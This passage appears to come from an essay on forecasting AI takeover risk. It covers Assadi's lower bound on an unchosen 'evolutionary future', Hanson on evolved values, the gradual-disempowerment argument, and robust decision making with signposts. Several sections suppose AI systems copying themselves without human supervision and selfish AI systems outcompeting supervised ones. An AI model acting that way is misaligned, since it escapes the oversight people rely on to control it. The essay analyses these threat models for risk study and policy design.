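In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median specialist gave it 3%. Both figures are above the 0.2% threshold, so if this were the disaster in question, both groups should support the $100 billion measure. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 2%, and officials would have to decide which group to believe. The two groups' short-run scores would barely help them decide.

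## Making claims that survive the unknowns

Officials who can't tell whose probabilities to believe may still be able to use a claim that requires less knowledge. A forecaster might give only a lower limit on a probability, say where a process will end without saying how it gets there, or predict only the direction of a change. Such claims are less detailed but more reliable, though each still depends on a premise that needs defending.

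### A lower limit on the chance of an unchosen future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

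Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that benefit whoever adopts them but lead somewhere that few people want to go.
- Strong coordination could achieve the same thing without a central authority. In the 1970s, licensed fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along by one spot each day.
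- A strong defensive advantage would let a group ignore its competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before farmers had ships that could reach them.

Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future if all three were absent. If it couldn't, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

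Suppose these chances are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. Their product is 0.21, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21%. It could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers. The formula assumes that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose control to AI. If there is a 10% chance that one of these happens, the lower limit falls to about 19%.

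This calculation avoids some of the problems with multiplying the probabilities of each step in a takeover scenario. The forecaster doesn't have to list future inventions or say which competitor will benefit from them. Inventions matter only if they affect one of the three conditions, for example by making it easier to verify treaties or to hide violations.

The result depends heavily on the premise that competition is certain to produce an unchosen future when all three conditions are absent. If there is only a 50% chance that it would, the guaranteed probability of an unchosen future is only 10.5%. One reason to doubt the premise is that unrestrained competition might happen to lead somewhere that people like. Another is that, as Assadi observes, many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a competitive disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil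 fuels. Assadi argues that technology has been changing too fast for competition to weed out such practices, and that competition may have time to do so once progress slows. That is plausible, but it reintroduces a forecast about technology.

Assadi concludes that anyone who dismisses the possibility of an evolutionary future has to be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold. If the conditions are independent, moderate confidence in each is enough. Someone who gives each one a 20% chance of being absent gets a lower limit of only 0.8% on the chance of an evolutionary future. But countries that distrust each other too much to form a world government will probably also find it hard to coordinate by treaty. If the first condition has a 20% chance of being absent, the second a 50% chance given that the first is absent, and the third a 40% chance given that both are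 absent, the lower limit rises to 4%.

The chances also depend on how long a period is considered. A world government with a 1% chance of collapsing each century would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, and Assadi points out that even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life. The 21% is therefore not an estimate for this century, and it isn't an estimate of machine takeover either, since competition could lead to many other futures that nobody chose.

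### Predicting the end without the path

Sometimes a forecaster can predict where selection will end without knowing the steps along the way. Biologists don't need to study any population's history to explain why about half the offspring of most species are male. When males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female. Parents who produce mostly sons then have more grandchildren, and the share of males rises. When females are scarce, the same process works in reverse.

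The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar prediction about minds in *On Evolved Values* (2021). Evolution gave people a jumble of desires, such as a taste for sugar, that led to more descendants in our ancestors' environments. These desires can stop having that effect when the environment changes. A mind that directly valued having more descendants could work out what to do in each new environment, so Hanson expects such minds to prevail if selection continues for long enough.

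Hanson thinks this will hold for both biological and artificial descendants, and under almost any political system. For example, if a government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who are good at winning its approval. However, this will only hold if minds can somehow inherit such an abstract value. In *Re: Evolved Preferences*, a 1997 message, Hanson wrote that the value had so far been too abstract for genes to code for.

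The prediction does not specify when the change will happen. If one mind in a million values descendants directly, and such minds leave 1% more copies per round than the rest, they will make up half the population after about 1,390 rounds. That is about 35,000 years if a round is a human generation, but less than four years if it is a day.

The main objection is that accurate copying or deliberate control could halt selection first. Selection can spread only variants that exist. If one copy in a trillion changes a mind's values, and a population makes a billion copies per round, such a change happens about once every 1,000 rounds. Few of those changes would produce a mind that values descendants above all else. But accurate copying doesn't stop selection among variants that already exist, and a mind that learns might change its values without any copying error.

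Deliberate control could deal with both problems. Assadi suggests that a civilisation run by advanced AI systems could use error correction to preserve their goals and reset any system whose goals had drifted. Hanson accepts that a strong civilisation-wide government could stop evolution, but thinks this would last only until the civilisation met aliens, and that it might decay before then. Control would also have to be nearly complete, because any population outside it could keep evolving and outgrow the rest.

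Hanson's claim is therefore most defensible as a claim about what happens if selection continues. Harris's proof that fitness converges is conditional too, since it requires an upper limit on fitness and locked copies. To turn Hanson's claim into a forecast, one would have to estimate the chance that nobody halts selection first, which involves much the same guesses about government and coordination as Assadi's formula.

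Even if selection continues, it might end in more than one way. Hanson added a note to the essay saying there may be many equilibria, including some in which maximising reproduction also serves other values. The forecaster would then need to know something about the path after all, as in Arthur's example of an island where drivers could settle on either side of the road.

Hanson partly revised his position in *More On Evolved Values*. Minds that want long-run influence also need allies, so they have a reason to profess values that attract allies. The values our descendants profess may therefore be closer to ours than Hanson had expected. That makes the prediction less alarming but also harder to test, because asking such minds what they value would not show whether it was right.

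### Predicting only the direction

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions and culture will serve people less as they come to need people less. People steer institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas have needed human brains. If AI fills these roles, that dependence weakens, even if no AI system seeks power and each one does what its user asks.

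The economic part of the argument starts from wages. Labour receives about 60% of national income in the United States, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP. People who lose their wages to AI also lose much of their influence as customers, unless they receive money from elsewhere.

The political part relies on a comparison with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Their governments can use that income to keep the loyalty of elites and the army, and can more easily ignore everyone else. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. It could share the money with its citizens, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed their support.

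The argument about culture resembles the earlier one about parasites with a second host, since machines could keep spreading an idea after it had ruined the people who held it. Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney," a volatile chatbot personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing in 2023, as an early example of a pattern that machines reproduce easily. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

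The direction of the pressure doesn't depend on which company wins or when AI reaches a particular level. But a stronger opposing pressure can outweigh it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. The examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. These cases show that people resist, but not that they usually succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

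*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that handing decisions to AI could be good for people. An AI system aligned with their interests might govern better than selfish or incompetent humans. The post also asks whether society could deal with problems as they appear. It could, if people still had the means to do so by then. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies the existential danger as the permanent loss of those means, rather than AI doing work people used to do.

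To test the claim about direction, researchers would have to measure both how much institutions need people and how well institutions serve them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the proportion of popular content that people create. These figures mostly measure need, but researchers could measure service by how often government policy changes after public opinion does. If institutions' need for people fell sharply in many countries over several decades and policy followed opinion as closely as before, that would be strong evidence against the claim. If people regularly took decisions back from AI systems when they wanted to, that would count against the further claim that the loss of influence is permanent.

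Existing cases are suggestive but don't settle the question. Norway stayed democratic after discovering oil, but its institutions were already strong. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they receive a large share of public spending in most rich countries. But they can vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so their treatment is weak evidence of what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

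*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If the teams win and their work expresses human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still doing part of it. Researchers may be able to test for this drift early by comparing what the teams produce with what people produce alone.

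### Choosing a policy without a forecast

Officials can also compare policies without first agreeing on a forecast. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed robust decision making, a method that looks for a policy that does reasonably well across many futures instead of the best policy for one predicted future. They designed it for "deep uncertainty", in which analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them.

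Suppose that a government can either wait or prepare. Preparing means building the capacity to shut down unsupervised copying of AI systems, but using it only if agreed warning signs appear. The scores, out of 100, are invented:

| Policy | AI progress stalls | AI advances and people keep control | Self-copying AI spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Prepare | 85 | 80 | 60 |

A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score any policy gets in that future. The largest regret is 50 for waiting and 15 for preparing, so preparing is the more robust choice. If the officials went by average scores instead, preparing would still be better whenever the chance that self-copying AI spreads is above about 23%. Officials could therefore agree to prepare even if some put that chance at 30% and others at 90%.

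The answer depends on which futures are in the table. Suppose we add one in which a government uses its shutdown powers to crush its opponents. Waiting scores 70 in that future and preparing scores 5. The largest regret for preparing is now 65, and waiting looks more robust. This is a realistic concern. Assadi warns that moves towards a world government, one of the obvious ways to restrain competition, would also increase the risk of global tyranny.

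Lempert and colleagues reduce the problem by having a computer generate hundreds to millions of futures and search for those in which a favoured policy does badly. People then revise the policy and run the search again. In a demonstration on sustainable development, the analysts rejected several candidates before finding a promising policy. It set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted measures every year to meet them, within a cost limit. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) call this kind of limit a "safety valve" in *Shaping the Future*. The team also asked experts to imagine surprises, added these to the model and tested the policy again.

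No computer model can include an invention that nobody has thought of. The best way to handle this within the method is to favour policies that can change, since these have some chance of coping with such an invention. Lempert and colleagues also describe the futures in which the chosen policy fails, so that officials know what risks they are taking.

### Signposts and short forecasts

An adaptive policy needs signposts, which are measurements that trigger a decision when they cross a threshold. Agreeing on the measurement, the threshold and the response beforehand makes it harder for people who would rather not act to dismiss a warning. In the earlier model of selfish and docile AI systems, selfish ones spread if people supervise less than about 48% of copying. Regulators who accepted that model could agree now to tighten the rules if the supervised share fell below 60%.

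The threshold also has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a harmful meme has a 5% advantage per round and a response takes 30 rounds to organise. If the signpost is a 10% share, the meme will have about 32% of the population by the time the response begins, compared with about 4% if the signpost is a 1% share.

Between signposts, forecasters can make short forecasts and revise them often. In the earlier example, where inventions randomly changed a meme's advantage, a forecast of the ratio between the two memes was typically wrong by a factor of about 12 for 100 rounds ahead, but by only about 8% for ten rounds ahead. A forecaster who measures the shares and the advantage again every ten rounds can keep the error near 8%.

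Making ten accurate short forecasts in a row is not the same as making an accurate long forecast at the start. Short forecasts help with decisions that officials can postpone or reverse, such as how strictly to supervise copying this year, but they help much less with releasing a self-copying program that nobody can recall.

### What ignorance implies about risk

A takeover isn't necessarily unlikely just because nobody can predict it. Jedlička argues that the probability of the gradual scenarios seems limited because the future probably has more branching points than they allow for. This is a good argument against any one detailed scenario, but a much weaker one against the general outcome, because many branches may lead there. If 600 of 1,000 equally likely histories end with machines in control, the chance of a takeover is 60%, even though each history has a probability of only 0.1%. If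 only six of the 1,000 end that way, the chance is 0.6%, so the number of branches alone doesn't determine how likely a takeover is.

The opposite inference, that a takeover must be fairly likely because nobody can rule it out, also fails. Someone might say the chance is 50%, since a takeover will either happen or not. But if we list a sudden takeover, a gradual takeover and no takeover as three equally likely outcomes, the chance becomes 67%. If we list one kind of takeover and three kinds of future without one, it becomes 25%. Our knowledge is the same each time, so the differences come only from how we divided the possibilities.

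Low estimates need evidence just as high ones do. This applies to the guess in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the outcomes it discusses are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Past survival is less reassuring than it seems. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) considers the argument that life's prospects must be good because it has progressed from simple replicators to intelligent beings. Even if this happens on only a tiny fraction of the planets where life begins, anyone able to think about the question will be on one of those planets. We would therefore see a long record of success whether such success was common or extremely rare. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that our existence is itself evidence for theories on which more observers exist. The fact that machines have not displaced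 people so far is also weak evidence that they won't, because until recently no machine was capable of it.
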